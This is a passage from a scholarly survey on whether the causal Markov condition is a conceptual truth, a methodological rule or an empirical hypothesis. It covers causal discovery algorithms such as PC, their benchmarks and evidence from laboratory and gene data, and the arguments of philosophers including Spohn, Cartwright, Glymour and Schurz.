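Errors in single tests also spread through the graph. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* describes how PC keeps a line it should remove when a test finds a dependence that isn't there. When a test misses a real dependence, PC deletes a true line and can record the wrong separating variables, which leads it to orient other arrows wrongly. The survey calls correct test decisions arguably the most fragile assumption in practice, more fragile than the Markov condition or faithfulness. But these assumptions are hard to separate. In the irrigation example, the test itself is sound but fails because the system is nearly unfaithful.

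### Conclusions that reverse as data accumulate

Kelly and Mayo-Wilson (2012), in *Causal Conclusions that Flip Repeatedly and Their Justification*, prove that a method need not improve steadily as the data grow. Their theorem covers any pointwise consistent method, including Bayesian ones, as long as the truth might be any linear system with normal errors or any system of discrete variables. Whatever direction such a method gives an arrow at some sample size, and however strong the connection, there are systems in which the method will almost certainly reverse the arrow at a larger sample size, then reverse it again, and so on. The number of reversals depends only on how many variables still look unconnected to the rest.

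The irrigation example shows one such reversal. With 1,000 cases, PC draws an arrow from irrigation to moisture. With 50,000, it detects the leftover correlation and no longer draws that arrow. Suppose the farmer also recorded the price of electricity, which has a very weak effect on irrigation and none on moisture. With enough data to detect that effect, PC identifies irrigation as a collider between price and moisture, so it draws the arrow from moisture to irrigation. A still weaker dependence between price and moisture could undo this conclusion too.

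Kelly and Mayo-Wilson ran four methods on one simulated system, a hundred times at each sample size. As the sample grew, all four tended to produce the true arrow, lose it and then recover it. PC and FCI, but not Conservative PC, had an extra spike of confidence around 10,000 cases. At that size, PC missed one dependence about a third of the time and inferred a collider, although the reverse arrow was equally simple and fit the data equally well.

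They don't conclude that the inference is worthless. They argue that if reversals are unavoidable, the best method is a consistent one that reverses its conclusions no more than necessary, and the methods that do this are provably those that prefer simpler graphs. This is a good reason to choose conservative PC over PC, and it does not rely on a prior that favours simple graphs. The argument offers less to the farmer, who has to decide about irrigation now and learns only that the method will reverse its conclusions as seldom as possible.

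The theorem does not apply to some methods because they drop its assumptions. If the errors are not normal, methods based on functional form can find the direction of an arrow without risking a reversal, but Kelly and Mayo-Wilson point out that they do so by giving no direction until the non-normality shows up in the data.

### The dispute with Freedman and Humphreys

In 1996, before most of these theorems existed, the philosopher Paul Humphreys and the statistician David Freedman published "The Grand Leap", a hostile review of *Causation, Prediction, and Search*. They argued that the book's claims to infer causes from associations were premature at best, that its assumptions already contained the link between causes and probabilities that the method was supposed to supply, and that its examples with real data looked more like failures than successes. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines replied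 the following year that the review misdescribed their claims, and Freedman and Humphreys renewed their criticism in 1999.

The dispute was part of an older one about searching data for models. As Glymour tells it, an influential tradition in statistics dismissed any such search as a "fishing expedition", partly because a model chosen to fit some data will usually fit new data less well. He answers that searching for a graph is a kind of estimation, like estimating a number, and that one can set aside part of the data to test the result. He concedes that a program cannot replace knowledge of the subject. For example, improbable runs of similar marks in a series of examination scores mean nothing to a computer, but they are evidence of cheating to someone who knows that the scores are listed in seating order.

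Both sides had a point about the assumptions. The methods do rely on causal assumptions, but those assumptions are general, while the conclusions, such as an arrow from moisture to irrigation, are specific. The critics were right to ask for more evidence. A proof of consistency shows only what follows if the assumptions hold, and in most applications to real data nobody knew the right answer to check the results against.

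### What simulations leave out

Researchers still evaluate most methods on simulated data, because real data with known causes are scarce. A typical simulation draws a random graph, gives each variable an equation with its own independent error, generates cases and compares the method's graph with the original. By Pearl and Verma's theorem, data produced in this way satisfy the causal Markov condition, unless the simulation deliberately violates causal sufficiency by hiding a common cause from the method. Ordinary simulations can therefore show how well a method works with near-cancellation and limited data, but they cannot test whether the condition holds in real systems.

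Kugler and colleagues compared two methods on simulated systems of 50 variables and 1,000 cases. DirectLiNGAM uses the non-normality of the errors to find the direction of every arrow. FLOP looks for the graph that best fits a linear model with normal errors, penalising extra arrows. It can only find the Markov equivalence class, so Kugler and colleagues picked a graph from that class at random. The simulated errors were not normal, so DirectLiNGAM's assumptions held and FLOP's did not, but FLOP still made fewer mistakes.

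This is because the usual random graphs contain many unshielded colliders, and their equivalence classes are often so small that few directions are left to guess. When Kugler and colleagues instead used chains of 50 variables without colliders, each class contained 50 graphs. FLOP still found the right lines but guessed their directions, and DirectLiNGAM did better. Other details also changed the ranking. FLOP got worse as the graphs became denser, which probably brought the systems closer to unfaithfulness, and DirectLiNGAM failed as the errors approached normality.

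Variance is another hidden clue. In the original four-variable system, rainfall and irrigation each have variance 1, moisture has variance 3 and plant growth has variance 4. Sorting the variables from lowest to highest variance puts causes before effects, with no test of independence. Variance builds up along the arrows in many simulations, and some well-known methods seem to have benefited from this unintentionally. With real data, the order can depend on the units. If the farmer recorded moisture in units ten times as large, its variance would drop from 3 to .03 and moisture would come first.

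*The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (Yi, He and colleagues, 2025) tests twelve methods on more than 2,400 simulated datasets that violate eight common assumptions, including faithfulness, causal sufficiency and perfect measurement. Differentiable methods, which turn the search for a graph into a smooth optimisation problem, performed well in every scenario except the one where all the variables were rescaled to have the same variance. This would be expected if the methods' success came partly from differences in variance.

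Rescaling also pushes the simulated systems towards unfaithfulness, so it does not make a benchmark neutral. Kugler and colleagues conjecture that every benchmark favours some method, and recommend that researchers vary each assumption gradually and report where their methods fail. They also consider pointwise consistency a poor mark of quality, because anyone can run a consistent method alongside an arbitrary one, return whichever graph scores better, and so obtain another consistent method.

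### Machines with known causes

In *The Causal Chambers*, Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann (2024) describe two small, computer-controlled laboratories they built, which come closer to what Freedman and Humphreys had asked for. In the wind tunnel, fans push air along while barometers measure its pressure. In the light tunnel, light passes through two rotating polarising filters to a set of sensors. The computer can set 21 of the wind tunnel's 32 variables and 32 of the light tunnel's 41. The devices can record millions of observations a day. Gamella and colleagues know the causal graph from physics and from randomised experiments, in which they set one variable and looked for changes in the others.

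They tried three methods, none of them PC. One used undisturbed data from the light tunnel, and another used data from interventions without information on which variables had been targeted. Both found the strong, linear effects of the light source on the sensors but did poorly on the angles of the filters, whose effects are non-linear, and on some small extra lights whose effects show only when the tunnel is fairly dark. The third method, designed for time series, did about as well as random guessing on the wind tunnel, although the data were of the kind it was meant for.

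Faithfulness can fail in ordinary equipment even without cancelling routes, as the filters illustrate. The light that gets through depends on the angle between them. If the computer drew both angles at random over a half-turn, every angle between the filters would be equally likely whatever the first filter's angle was. The light would then be independent of each filter's angle taken alone, as in the example of the two coins and the bell. In another configuration of the wind tunnel, a controller keeps adjusting the fans to hold the pressure constant, much like Hoover's central bank, so researchers can test how a method handles a deliberate cancellation.

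Whether a method recovers the correct graph is only indirect evidence about the causal Markov condition, because the method can also go wrong through failures of faithfulness or statistical error. But when the true graph is known, one can test the condition directly by checking each independence it entails. A million observations are enough to detect a partial correlation of .003. Gamella and colleagues mention one case where a naive test would fail. The weather outside changes all the barometer readings together, so they stay correlated even when one fixes the recorded causes. The obvious explanation is an omitted common cause, and here, unlike in a survey, one can confirm it by measuring the pressure outside.

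Another experiment by Gamella and colleagues is relevant to modularity. They predicted the reading of a light sensor from different sets of variables and then intervened on the system. Predictions from the sensor's direct causes, the settings of the light source, remained the most stable. Adding other variables improved the predictions on the original data but made them worse once an intervention affected those variables. A modular system should behave this way, though the result is hardly surprising in a chamber designed with separately adjustable parts. Gamella and colleagues see the chambers as a sanity check and warn that success there may not carry over to more complex systems.

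### Genes

Biologists can now do something similar with genes. *CausalBench* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2022) uses two existing datasets in which experimenters suppressed one gene at a time and measured the activity of many genes in each cell. Each dataset has about 160,000 cells, including some 11,000 with no gene suppressed. The experimenters suppressed 622 genes in one type of cell and 383 in the other. Measuring single cells avoids a problem that Glymour described for older data, in which each measurement pooled many cells. If genes affect each other non-linearly, two genes that are conditionally independent within each cell can lose that independence in the pooled sums.

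Nobody knows the true graph here, so Chevalley and colleagues compared the inferred arrows with databases of known interactions and with the effects of suppressing genes, measured in a held-out fifth of the cells. Methods that used the interventions did no better than methods that used only the undisturbed cells, although they do better on simulated data. Methods based on causal theory, including PC, also did not beat methods without that basis.

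This is disappointing, since people want to use the methods on this kind of data. But it is a poor test of any single assumption. Genes regulate each other in loops, cells in the same batch may influence each other, and each cell is at its own stage of development, which acts as an unmeasured common cause. Many of the methods also could not handle so many genes at once, which Chevalley and colleagues name as one of the main limits on performance.

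### Checks that need no known answer

Even when the true causes are unknown, researchers can test whether a method's results are consistent with one another. In *Self-Compatibility*, Faller, Vankadara and colleagues (2023) run the same method on different subsets of the variables and check whether a single causal system could account for all the resulting graphs.

For example, B and C may have a hidden common cause in a system A – B – C – D, where A is independent of C and B is independent of D. Applied to A, B and C alone, PC finds a collider at B and concludes that C causes B. Applied to B, C and D alone, it finds a collider at C and concludes that B causes C. Both cannot be true in an acyclic system, so some assumption has failed, in this case causal sufficiency. A failure of faithfulness or a mistake in a test can produce the same kind of conflict, so the conflict alone does not show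 which of the three is responsible.

Faller and colleagues say that passing the test is necessary for a good result but not sufficient, and argue that passing is strong evidence when compatible graphs would tightly restrict the data. The test can miss an error when effects cancel exactly. In the original system where rainfall's effects on irrigation cancel, every correlation is the same as in a system where irrigation really does cause moisture. PC's graphs for all the subsets therefore agree with one another and are all compatible with the wrong answer.

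## Is the condition a conceptual truth, a methodological posture or an empirical hypothesis?

Suppose engineers build a box with a button and two lights. On half of the presses both lights flash, and on the other half neither does. Covering or smashing one light doesn't affect the other. The engineers take the box apart and find no event between the button and the lights that distinguishes the presses that make the lights flash from those that don't. This is a version of Cartwright's factory example. People who agree on these facts could still disagree about what they mean for the causal Markov condition.

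- If the condition is a conceptual truth, it is part of what "cause" means, so something in the description must be wrong. Perhaps the two flashes are really one event, or one flash causes the other, or the engineers have missed something. A coherent story in which the condition fails is enough to refute this reading.
- If the condition is a methodological posture, it is a rule about how to investigate, and the engineers should keep looking. One box cannot refute a rule, but a long record of futile searches and false conclusions would be a reason to drop it.
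- If the condition is an empirical hypothesis, it is a generalisation about the systems that scientists study. An imaginary box has no bearing on it, and a real one refutes it or limits its range.

Writers often use more than one of these readings. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines mostly treat the condition as a hypothesis, but describe part of it as a convention about how to draw graphs.

### Spohn's definition of a cause

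The philosopher Spohn makes the strongest conceptual claim, in *Bayesian Nets Are All There Is To Causal Dependence*. A Bayesian net is a graph and a probability distribution that together satisfy the Markov condition and minimality. Spirtes and colleagues leave "cause" undefined and assume that true causal graphs are Bayesian nets. Spohn turns this assumption into a definition, in which the direct causes of A are the members of the smallest set of variables preceding A in time that makes A independent of all the other preceding variables.

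Under this definition, what counts as a cause depends heavily on which variables we consider. If the only variables are the mercury and the storm, and the mercury drops first, then the drop is a direct cause of the storm. Once we add the air pressure, it no longer is. In Hesslow's example, if we consider only birth control pills and thrombosis, the two are independent and the pills are not a cause, but they become one when we add pregnancy.

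Spohn admits that this is hard to accept. He responds that the real causal relations are the ones in a single net containing every variable needed to describe reality completely. Its probabilities are the degrees of belief of someone who has all the facts. He concedes that both the net and the probabilities are ill-defined, but he thinks philosophers cannot avoid referring to them.

Spohn's argument starts from how Spirtes and colleagues deal with counterexamples. Whenever a causal graph fails the condition, they find a more detailed graph that satisfies it, for example by including the exact speed and angle of the pool balls. Spohn asks why this always works. One answer is that we have an independent notion of causation and the detailed graphs just happen to satisfy the condition, but he finds such luck incredible. Another is that causation is really deterministic and Pearl and Verma's theorem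 explains the success. He doubts this too, because he thinks every problem about probabilistic causes comes up again for deterministic ones. The remaining answer is that we don't count a graph as the final causal graph until it satisfies the condition.

However, causally unconnected influences might be independent as a general fact about the world, perhaps because of how the universe began. It would also be incredible if energy were conserved in every experiment by luck, but that doesn't make conservation part of the meaning of "energy".

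Quantum correlations pose a different difficulty for the view that the condition is a conceptual truth. Spohn calls them a disturbing exception and says no more about them. Allen and colleagues describe the source of an entangled pair as a common cause that does not screen off its effects, and physicists can understand this description and argue about whether it is right. If screening off were part of the meaning of "common cause", the description would be a contradiction, like "married bachelor".

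Spohn concedes that his thesis would be false if common causes that fail to screen off their effects were normal and unsurprising, as Cartwright holds. That makes a claim about our concept depend on how often such common causes occur. He does say that the claim is a priori but not necessary, meaning that the causal facts could have differed from the complete net but cannot turn out to differ from it. Even so, we would have to find out from experience whether such common causes are rare.

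### Reducing causes to probabilities

Spohn's definition is one of several attempts to reduce causation to probability. Kistler (2025), in *Metaphysics of Causation*, surveys the main accounts of causation, including those based on conditional probabilities and Bayesian nets, and concludes that none provides a complete reduction.

The simplest reductions identify causal structure with patterns of correlation. They fail when causal routes cancel, which is why Papineau gave up his earlier theory. Spohn's definition handles these cases better because it uses the time order and holds the earlier variables fixed. Among women who are not pregnant, pills raise the probability of thrombosis, so the definition correctly counts pills as a direct cause. It also gives the right result in the example of the two coins and the bell, since each coin makes a difference to the bell once we know how the other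 landed.

Exact relations between variables are harder to handle. In the seedling example, the lamp is on exactly when the switch is, so the state of either one makes growth independent of the other. The lamp and the switch each form a smallest set, so the definition doesn't determine the cause of growth. Spohn says there is always exactly one smallest set, but the proof requires every combination of values to be possible.

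Schurz (2015), in *Causality and Unification*, describes an extreme version of the problem. Suppose that in a chain of three events, each happens if and only if the one before it does. Each event then screens off the other two from each other, so the probabilities do not reveal the chain's direction. Schurz thinks the direction can be recovered in practice because small outside disturbances affect each event separately. This requires the disturbances to be independent, as does the theorem about structural equations.

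Cartwright's factory shows what else can go wrong. Suppose that an engineer sometimes opens a drain in advance, so that none of the chemical collects in the tank. The drain has nothing to do with the pollutant, which leaves the chimney slightly after the chemical would have reached the tank. On days when Cheap-but-Dirty runs its process, the probabilities are:

| | Pollution overall | Pollution if the tank has the chemical | Pollution if it does not |
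|---|---|---|---|
| Drain closed | .8 | 1 | 0 |
| Drain open | .8 | (never happens) | .8 |

For these variables, Spohn's definition counts both the chemical and the drain as direct causes of pollution, because pollution depends entirely on the chemical when the drain is closed and entirely on the drain when the tank is empty. Opening the drain would therefore reduce pollution by removing the chemical and directly increase it by exactly the same amount. But it would be obvious to anyone who had seen the plant that the drain has no effect on pollution.

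Spohn could reply that a more detailed description would include the reaction itself, and that the strange arrows would then disappear. That is probably true for any real factory. But the definition then gives sensible results only if such an intermediate event always exists, which Cartwright denies. The example also shows why unfaithful cases matter to anyone who wants to reduce causes to probabilities. A researcher who treats the condition as a hypothesis can take the exact cancellation as a sign that the graph is wrong. If the condition defines what a cause is, the graph can be wrong only if variables are missing from it.

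### What the idea of a cause contains

Hausman and Woodward argue for a more modest conceptual claim, that the condition is implicit in thinking of causes as ways of controlling their effects. They don't define causes by probabilities. The best evidence for their claim is that most of us would not accept a correlation between leaks in barometers and moisture in the air as a brute fact.

A person could believe that leaks in barometers and moisture in the air are correlated for no reason without misunderstanding the word "cause". The belief is odd, but they can still say, correctly, that pumping the mercury up or down does not affect storms and that falling pressure brings storms on. Hausman and Woodward's argument needs the premise that such brute correlations do not occur, and a person can doubt this premise while agreeing with everyone else about what the concept of cause is for.

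Glymour has suggested that the content of the concept is a question for psychology, and psychologists have run relevant experiments. Bob Rehder and Russell Burnett taught people about made-up categories, such as a species of shrimp, and told them which features caused which. They then described a member of the category, leaving out one feature, and asked how likely it was to have that feature. If one feature causes three others, anyone who follows the causal Markov condition and takes the stated graph to be complete should ignore two of the effects when judging the third, once they know whether the cause is present.

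In five experiments that Rehder and Burnett published in 2005, people's answers generally fitted the predictions of Bayesian nets quite well but consistently violated screening off. The more of the typical features an animal had, the more likely people thought it was to have the missing one, even when they already knew whether the cause was present. Rehder and Burnett suggested that people assume some underlying mechanism that makes an animal a well-functioning member of its kind.

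Juhwa Park and Steven Sloman tested an explanation of this sort in 2013. They varied whether a common cause produced its two effects through the same mechanism or through different ones. People respected screening off when the mechanisms were different, but when the mechanism was the same, they used one effect to predict the other even though they knew the cause was present.

This is not necessarily a mistake. Suppose that a cause sets off a shared mechanism 80 per cent of the time, and that a working mechanism produces each effect 90 per cent of the time, independently. Given the cause, each effect has probability .8 × .9, or .72. If one effect is absent, the mechanism has probably failed, and the probability of the other falls to .26. Someone who reasons like this violates the condition for the graph the experimenter drew, but not for a graph that includes the mechanism. Park and Sloman's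 participants may have been doing what Hausman and Woodward did when they added a "firing" to Cartwright's factory.

The experiments therefore give limited support to each side. People do not treat a stated common cause as screening off its effects by definition, which is some evidence against the view that screening off is built into ordinary causal talk. But their departures from screening off follow a pattern that the condition can explain. Glymour describes a related result about a model of how people judge the strength of causes, which the psychologist Patricia Cheng proposed and supported with many experiments. The model is mathematically equivalent to a particular kind of causal graph, and the Markov condition yields new predictions from it.

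It is also unclear how far evidence about ordinary people can settle a conceptual question. People make systematic mistakes about probability, and nobody concludes that the laws of probability are false. Similarly, a philosopher can hold that the condition belongs to the best version of our concept of causation, even if people's judgments in experiments violate it. But the philosopher then needs a reason for calling this version the best, and the usual reason, that it works well in science, is an appeal to experience or at least to usefulness.

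### Adopting the condition as a rule

Pearl uses the condition to judge whether a model includes enough variables. This amounts to a rule for treating an unexplained dependence as a sign of a missing cause.

How natural this reading seems depends partly on what the probabilities represent. *Should Causal Models always be Markovian?* notes that Pearl and most of the other founders of Bayesian networks took them to be degrees of belief, though the paper itself treats them as objective. If they are someone's degrees of belief, the condition is a requirement on how that person organises their opinions, and survey data cannot refute it. If they describe a population, the population can violate the condition.

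Astronomers have followed a similar rule about unseen planets. In the 1840s Uranus did not move as Newton's laws predicted, so astronomers inferred that another planet was pulling on it, and they found Neptune. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, they inferred a planet called Vulcan, but nobody found it. Einstein later explained Mercury's motion by replacing Newton's theory of gravity. The rule was sensible both times, so a search rule can be good without guaranteeing that there is something to find.

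However, the rule doesn't specify when to stop looking for a missing cause. For entangled particles, Bell's theorem shows that no ordinary missing cause can explain the correlations. Someone who regards the condition purely as a methodological posture can accept this and stop looking, but they are then letting evidence about the world decide where the rule applies.

Kugler and colleagues state a version of the methodological view that is harder to dispute. They hold that the Markov assumption is true by construction once researchers decide that a structural causal model describes their variables. Such a model has independent error terms, so the condition follows by the theorem. They think it makes sense to try to learn a causal graph only after making this decision. Most people who design the methods do work this way. But Kugler and colleagues call the decision a substantive commitment, and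 a set of variables may not satisfy it. For example, someone who measures total cholesterol, or household spending on overlapping categories, can commit to a structural model and be wrong.

In "Beware of the DAG!" (2010), the statistician Philip Dawid warns against reading causes into a graph just because it describes the independences in some data. The fork and the chain for smoking, yellowed fingers and lung cancer both have the Markov property, so that property cannot be what makes a model's arrows causal.

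In Dawid's approach, a researcher states separately how the undisturbed system relates to the system under intervention. The researcher adds a variable to the graph that records whether a barometer's mercury is moving naturally or someone is setting it with a pump. The claim that the mercury does not cause storms then becomes the claim that storms are equally frequent in both situations, which the researcher can check by using a pump. The need for such a check counts against the idea that adopting a rule is enough to justify a causal reading, and also against taking Pearl's mark of a complete model as a mark of a correct one.

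Cartwright objects that needing an assumption is not evidence that it is true. She replies "when you don't know, you don't know" to researchers who say they could not draw conclusions without the condition. Suppose a farmer decides to water a field because the PC algorithm has found that moisture affects growth. The farmer needs the condition to be true of the field, however useful researchers find it to assume.

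Glymour's partial reply is that the programs often draw no conclusion. Given the data used in *The Bell Curve*, for example, they report that any number of causal models could explain the correlations. He thinks this is useful because social scientists would otherwise read their own prejudices into the data. But a program that gives this result has still assumed the condition, so it can detect only the uncertainty that remains if the condition is true.

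Cartwright's objection therefore counts against treating a conclusion as established because the rule led to it, but not against using the rule to decide what to investigate. In the barometer case, someone who followed the rule would suspect an unmeasured cause of both leaks and moisture. If there were none, they would lose some time but still correctly predict that pumping the mercury has no effect on storms.

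### The evidence for an empirical hypothesis

Spirtes and colleagues justify the condition by appealing to the theorem about deterministic systems with independent errors and to our experience with systems we can run repeatedly. Glymour later added that the argument applies only to systems without feedback.

Spohn is not quite satisfied with either ground. He thinks the first postpones the problem, because it requires an account of deterministic causes, and the second shows how skilled we are at choosing suitable parts of reality to study. The second remark is a good one, because engineers build circuits out of components that do not interfere with one another, so it's no surprise that circuits satisfy the condition. Experience with such systems is evidence for the condition, but it is partly evidence that people can build them.

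Glymour thinks the condition is like the claim that rabbits have no opposable thumbs, but much more general. A rabbit with thumbs might turn up by chance, or a geneticist might produce one, but trying to catch rabbits by their thumbs would still be a bad strategy. On this view a few violations would matter little, and the factory would be an anomaly even if somebody built it. He does not think the condition is part of an exact and well-tested theory of the universe, as the limit on the speed of light is, or that any argument shows it would be irrational to doubt it.

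He supports the claim with five applications in which later evidence agreed with what his group's programs had inferred. The clearest concerns the grass *Spartina* in the Cape Fear estuary. From 45 samples and 14 measured variables, the programs inferred that only acidity directly affected how much grass grew. Regression methods gave various answers, and the biologist who had collected the data believed that salt mattered too. The biologist's doctoral thesis turned out to contain a greenhouse experiment on grass from the same estuary. It varied acidity, salt and aeration. Acidity affected growth, but salt and aeration made no difference when acidity was held constant.

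In another case, Glymour and Marek Druzdzel predicted in 1993 that universities could reduce their dropout rates by admitting students with higher test scores. Carnegie Mellon changed its scholarship formula accordingly. Scores rose every year and the dropout rate fell, though without a comparison group we can't tell how much of the fall the change caused. In a third case, the programs correctly identified the four of seven psychological tests that had played no part in a combined score, whereas regression had found only two of them.

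The grass example is good evidence that the method can work, since an experiment checked the answer. It is weaker evidence for the condition, because the surprising finding that salt had no direct effect relies on faithfulness. Five successes selected by the method's inventor also don't show how often it fails, and the gene data in CausalBench were much less encouraging.

### The charge that nothing could count against it

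Critics complain that defenders of the condition explain away every counterexample. If two trends are correlated, defenders say that the probabilities do not match the graph. If the factory's products are correlated, they say that there must be an event in between. If a magnet's past matters given its present state, they say that the description of its state is incomplete, and if two sums share a component, they say that the sums are not distinct variables. Each answer may be right, but if defenders can reconcile the condition with any evidence, we learn nothing from it.

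The charge is partly unfair. When a defender blames an apparent counterexample on one of the mistakes Glymour lists, such as merging different values of a variable or mixing different kinds of system, we can test the explanation by undoing the mistake and checking whether the independence returns. The objection does apply when the defender postulates a cause that nobody can look for.

Another part of the charge has a mathematical basis. Schurz reports a theorem, which he proved with Alexander Gebharter, that the Markov condition and minimality together rule out no probability distribution. If all combinations of values are possible, one can start from a graph with an arrow between every pair of variables, which fits any data, and delete the arrows that make no difference to the probabilities.

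Even if causes must come before their effects, the condition can always be satisfied by postulating a single hidden variable, earlier than everything else, whose value determines the value of every measured variable. Given the hidden variable's value, the measured variables cannot vary, so they are independent of one another. Minimality holds too, since each measured variable that varies at all depends on the hidden one.

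Schurz discusses occasionalism, an old theory of this kind, in which God directly causes every event and events do not cause each other. He objects that it doesn't explain why air pressure screens off the mercury from the storm. An occasionalist can only answer that God wants exactly those combinations of values, and then the causal structure plays no part in the explanation.

The theorem implies that defenders cannot say that all known systems confirm the condition unless they add some assumption about which graph is right. Schurz points out that critics need such an assumption too. The probabilities in Cartwright's factory do not refute the condition by themselves, because a graph with an arrow from the chemical to the pollutant fits them perfectly. To get a counterexample, she has to add that the chemical does not cause the pollutant, and we need some other way to know this, such as draining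 the tank.

### Causation as a theoretical concept

Schurz thinks it is normal for a basic scientific principle like the Markov condition to exclude nothing by itself, and compares causation with force. Newton's second law equates the total force on a body with its mass times its acceleration. This law alone excludes no motion, because one can always invent forces that fit. It gains content when physicists add laws for particular forces, such as gravity. The concept of force gets its meaning from the whole theory, not from a single observation. Schurz proposes that "cause" gets its meaning in the same way, from a theory with the Markov condition and minimality at its core.

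He believes in causes because they explain two puzzling facts about probabilities. Holding a third variable fixed makes some correlations vanish, and it makes some independent variables correlated. For example, the height of a tower and the height of the sun are independent, but among towers with shadows of the same length, taller towers go with a higher sun. Arrows that transmit influence only from causes to effects explain both facts. The explanation is also compact, since there are 11,520 statements about whether two of ten variables are dependent given some of the others, but a graph of those variables has at most 45 arrows. This is a good argument when the true graph has few arrows. If every pair of variables needs an arrow, the graph entails no independences, so it explains none.

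Schurz then lists what one can add to the core and what each addition excludes.

| Added to the Markov condition and minimality | What should then never occur |
|---|---|
| nothing | nothing is excluded |
| faithfulness | three variables that are independent in pairs, with each pair dependent given the third |
| faithfulness, and causes precede effects | an event that screens off two earlier events from each other |
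| faithfulness, and no influence is faster than light | an event that screens off two others, though no light signal from it could reach either |
| separate interventions on X and on Y, and no feedback | X responds to interventions on Y, and Y to interventions on X |

The third row follows in a few steps. If X and Y are correlated, some path without a collider connects them. If a later event Z screens them off from each other, then by faithfulness Z must block this path, so Z lies between X and Y on it. Since the path has no colliders, at least one arrow leads out of Z, and the arrows continue in the same direction until they reach X or Y. So Z causes X or Y, although it happened later.

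The theatre troupe behaves as the theory predicts. If the company cancels whenever either actor is ill, cancellation comes after both illnesses and does not screen them off from each other. Each actor is ill on 64 per cent of cancelled nights. If their illnesses were independent on those nights, both would be ill on 41 per cent of them, but both are ill on only 27 per cent.

The clerk's evening stamp screens off two earlier events from each other, which is the forbidden pattern, but only because of the exact probabilities the clerk chose. If the clerk instead stamped the record with probability .9 when both events happened, .5 when one did and .1 when neither did, both events would occur on stamped days with probability .72, compared with .67 if they were independent on those days. The prediction is therefore that nobody will find such a pattern unless someone has arranged it. As Schurz says,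 faithfulness has exceptions, so it adds only that certain patterns are very improbable in systems whose causal strengths fluctuate a little.

The last row does not depend on faithfulness. If a pump acts directly on X and on nothing else, and moving the pump changes the probabilities of Y, then some open path runs from the pump through X to Y. The path enters X by an arrow, so it must also leave X by one, or X would be a collider and block it. X therefore causes Y. Likewise, if an intervention on Y changes X, then Y causes X, and the graph contains a cycle. When each variable is measured once and we know from the order of events that there is no feedback, finding that each variable responds to an intervention on the other would contradict the theory.

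To apply this, one needs to know that the pump has no other connection to the system. Schurz covers this by assuming that most human actions on a system are independent of everything in it that they do not affect. This is plausible, and experimenters rely on it daily, but it is also an instance of the principle that causally unconnected things are uncorrelated. So a failed prediction would not by itself show whether the fault lay in the condition, the assumption about actions or the assumption that there is no feedback. The same is true of Newton's laws, yet physicists were still able to discover that Mercury's orbit refuted them.

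Schurz acknowledges that the comparison with force is also less favourable in how much each theory predicts. Adding a law of gravity to Newton's core produces exact predictions of planets' positions, whereas adding faithfulness, time order or interventions to the causal core excludes only a few patterns of dependence. He concludes that one can give the theory of causation empirical content, but less of it, and less easily, than in physics.

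Schurz also limits the condition to physically possible systems "in an intended domain", and he takes no position on whether that domain includes every such system. Quantum correlations make the limit necessary, but if the domain is just wherever the condition holds, the condition is again open to the charge of emptiness. One would have to describe the domain in other terms and then look for violations within it. The usual description, "large-scale systems", isn't quite right, because Storz and colleagues violated Bell's inequality with circuits they describe as macroscopic. "Systems that nobody has isolated in order to preserve entanglement" is better, because one can tell whether a system meets this description without testing for screening off. A box with a button and two lights would meet it, and so would a real Cheap-but-Dirty factory.
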